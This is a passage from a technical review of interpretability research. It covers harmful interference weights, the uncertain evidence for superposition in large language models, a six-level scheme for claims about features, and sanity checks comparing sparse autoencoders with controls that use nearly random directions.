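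½ w² × mean of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the output token. Take a weight of 2 from a token found at 1 per cent of positions. If the model gives the output token a probability of one half at those positions, the effectiveness is 0.005. If the probability is one in 10,000, the same weight is 2,500 times less effective.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

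mean of [ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·t ]

Here t is 1 if the output token comes next and 0 otherwise. A negative result means the model would do better without the weight.

The clearest example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to follow "IN" with "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For this weight, t is always 0 and w is positive, so the logarithm is always negative and the weight can only do harm. Its effect is small because other parts of the model push the score of "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

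The model filters interference when it adds its components' scores to make the full prediction. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the fully connected layer to "ATION". None of them puts "E" first, but all three score it fairly highly, so it has the highest total. Competition between output tokens thus provides some of the filtering that the ReLU and negative bias provide in the toy model.

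The researchers measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. They found that 47.6 per cent helped on average, 12.7 per cent were dead, and the remaining 40 per cent or so were harmful, though many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones, and the weights with the largest effects were helpful.

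Size was a poor guide. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to sensible outputs, but those of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages led to Arabic script. Removing weights in order of effectiveness worked much better:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss, from 3.38 |
|---|---|
| Least effective 45% | 0.0001 |
| Least effective 70% | 0.01 |
| Least effective 85% | 0.07 |

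Even the last version keeps about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Filtering out interference therefore doesn't make the model simple enough to understand. The researchers blame the choice of features and suspect that a better set would need fewer connections.

This is good evidence that interference like that in toy models also occurs in a trained language model. It is less clear how much of it would remain in a better-trained model. The researchers trained on about 98 million tokens, seen once each, and the loss was still falling when they stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Input tokens are also an easy case because only one occurs at each position, whereas the difficult errors in the toy model came from features that were active at the same time.

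### Do large language models use superposition?

Those who think the findings hold in language models start from the toy models. Text has many properties, most of them rare, and a network can represent rare features in shared dimensions with little added error. If large models do this, their neurons should be polysemantic, and sparse dictionaries should find units with clearer meanings than the neurons. Both predictions have held up. Barez and colleagues note that autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, that many have a clearer meaning than single neurons, and that changing some of them alters the model's behaviour.

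Even so, they conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Polysemantic neurons have other causes, including accidents of training in layers that have more neurons than they need. Dictionary methods can also return interpretable features when there is no superposition. For example, an autoencoder could recover the directions of the two orthogonal features rotated by 45 degrees, and these would be much clearer than the neurons, although they don't overlap. We should therefore expect to find clearer units than neurons with or without superposition.

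More specific evidence for superposition in language models is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found three Pythia neurons that together pick out "social security", which looked to them like superposition. Shi and colleagues stress that Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. Each neuron might also detect some finer combination of properties. Another argument is that loss in open language models falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, as a toy model by Liu and colleagues predicts. However, that comparison treats tokens as the features and covers only the output layer, so it provides little evidence about intermediate layers.

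Toy models also predict that overlapping features make a network easier to fool, because an attacker can activate many small interferences at once. In the 2022 experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later test on small classifiers in which all 1,000 attacks failed once there were as many dimensions as classes. In larger networks, researchers must estimate the number of features, and their estimates conflict. One group found signs of less superposition in networks trained to resist attacks, while another found that the effective number of features can rise with such training.

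Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels:

| Claim | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| The layer represents the feature | Some decoder predicts it better than a guess that ignores the layer |
| The feature is accessible | A stated type of decoder recovers it within a fixed tolerance |
| The direction is correct | The method finds the feature's own direction |
| The description can replace the activations | The model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction |
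| The model uses the feature | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route |
| The mechanism is correct | The explanation predicts results it was not fitted to |

Probes reach the first two levels. Interventions on the circle that represents the days of the week changed the model's answers, so they reach the fifth level. But they don't show that anyone has identified every feature involved.

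None of the six levels measures how many features a layer has. Showing superposition, in the sense of more features than dimensions, would require meeting the second level for that many features with the same decoder. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 dimensions, that means choosing more than 2,304 distinct properties of text in advance, not rewordings of each other, and showing that one decoder recovers them all. Neither survey contains such a test.

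Models trained on board games offer a compromise between small networks and language models, because researchers know many of the properties that such a model should track. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on written chess moves, where the properties were facts such as "there is a knight on F3". On a scale where 1 is perfect, single autoencoder units detected these properties with a score of 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. Autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11. The autoencoders for the trained model had therefore found something it learned, but they missed much of what a probe could detect. The study tested autoencoders rather than superposition, since nobody showed that the model had more features than dimensions.

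### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

A method can score well on a language model without having learned much about its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 units on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and comparing them with three deliberately restricted controls. The first kept its feature directions fixed at random values. The second could adjust them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The third had a fixed encoder, the part that decides when each unit is active.

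They had GPT-4o-mini describe each unit from the texts that activated it most. A second copy then used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated the unit, where half did and half did not. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 88 per cent for the one with nearly random directions. On three other tests the results were:

| Test | Fully trained | Nearly random directions | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
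|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a named property with one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

An edit in the last row might change Paris's country to Japan but leave its language as French. The paper's summary reports a closer result of 0.69 for detecting properties, from a control with fixed directions drawn to match the spread of real activations. Its headline numbers therefore combine the best scores from different controls.

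"Nearly random" also needs qualifying, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of falling within 37 degrees of a given feature, but a partial match can still be useful. When they tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps such a match at about 0.31, detection fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Most of the performance therefore doesn't depend on directions closely matching features, although editing gets worse when the directions can't move at all.

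Shi and colleagues add that the controls still learned much, including their thresholds and whichever half the experimenters left free to train. Editing scores at two other sites, in Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, were all near 0.5, so only layer 12 is informative for that test. The fully trained autoencoders were better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

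In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, one popular design found only 3 of 3,200 true directions, while another, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. Yet on Gemma's activations, the handicapped versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained one, as happened with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple data. That may be right, but the scores can't establish it, because a test that gives similar scores to learned and random directions wouldn't show it if TopK had found the true features.

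### What an interpretability score leaves open

A good description score shows only that the texts that activate a unit have something in common, which was often true of random directions in BERT. A large dictionary can also raise the score, because when an experimenter picks the best of 73,728 units for a property, one of them may well track it by chance. The score then depends on the model's activations and the number of units searched, as well as on the directions the method learned.

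Any method judged this way needs a control that goes through the same labelling and scoring. For SNMF, one could leave Z at its random starting values, prune it as usual, fit only Y, and compare the scores with those of the fitted features.

Tests with a target fixed in advance can do better. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. They checked whether editing a few units had the same effect as copying in activations from a changed sentence. Autoencoders with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. This supports the claim that the trained directions capture something the model uses for this task, but it doesn't show that each direction is a separate feature or that the layer has more features than dimensions.
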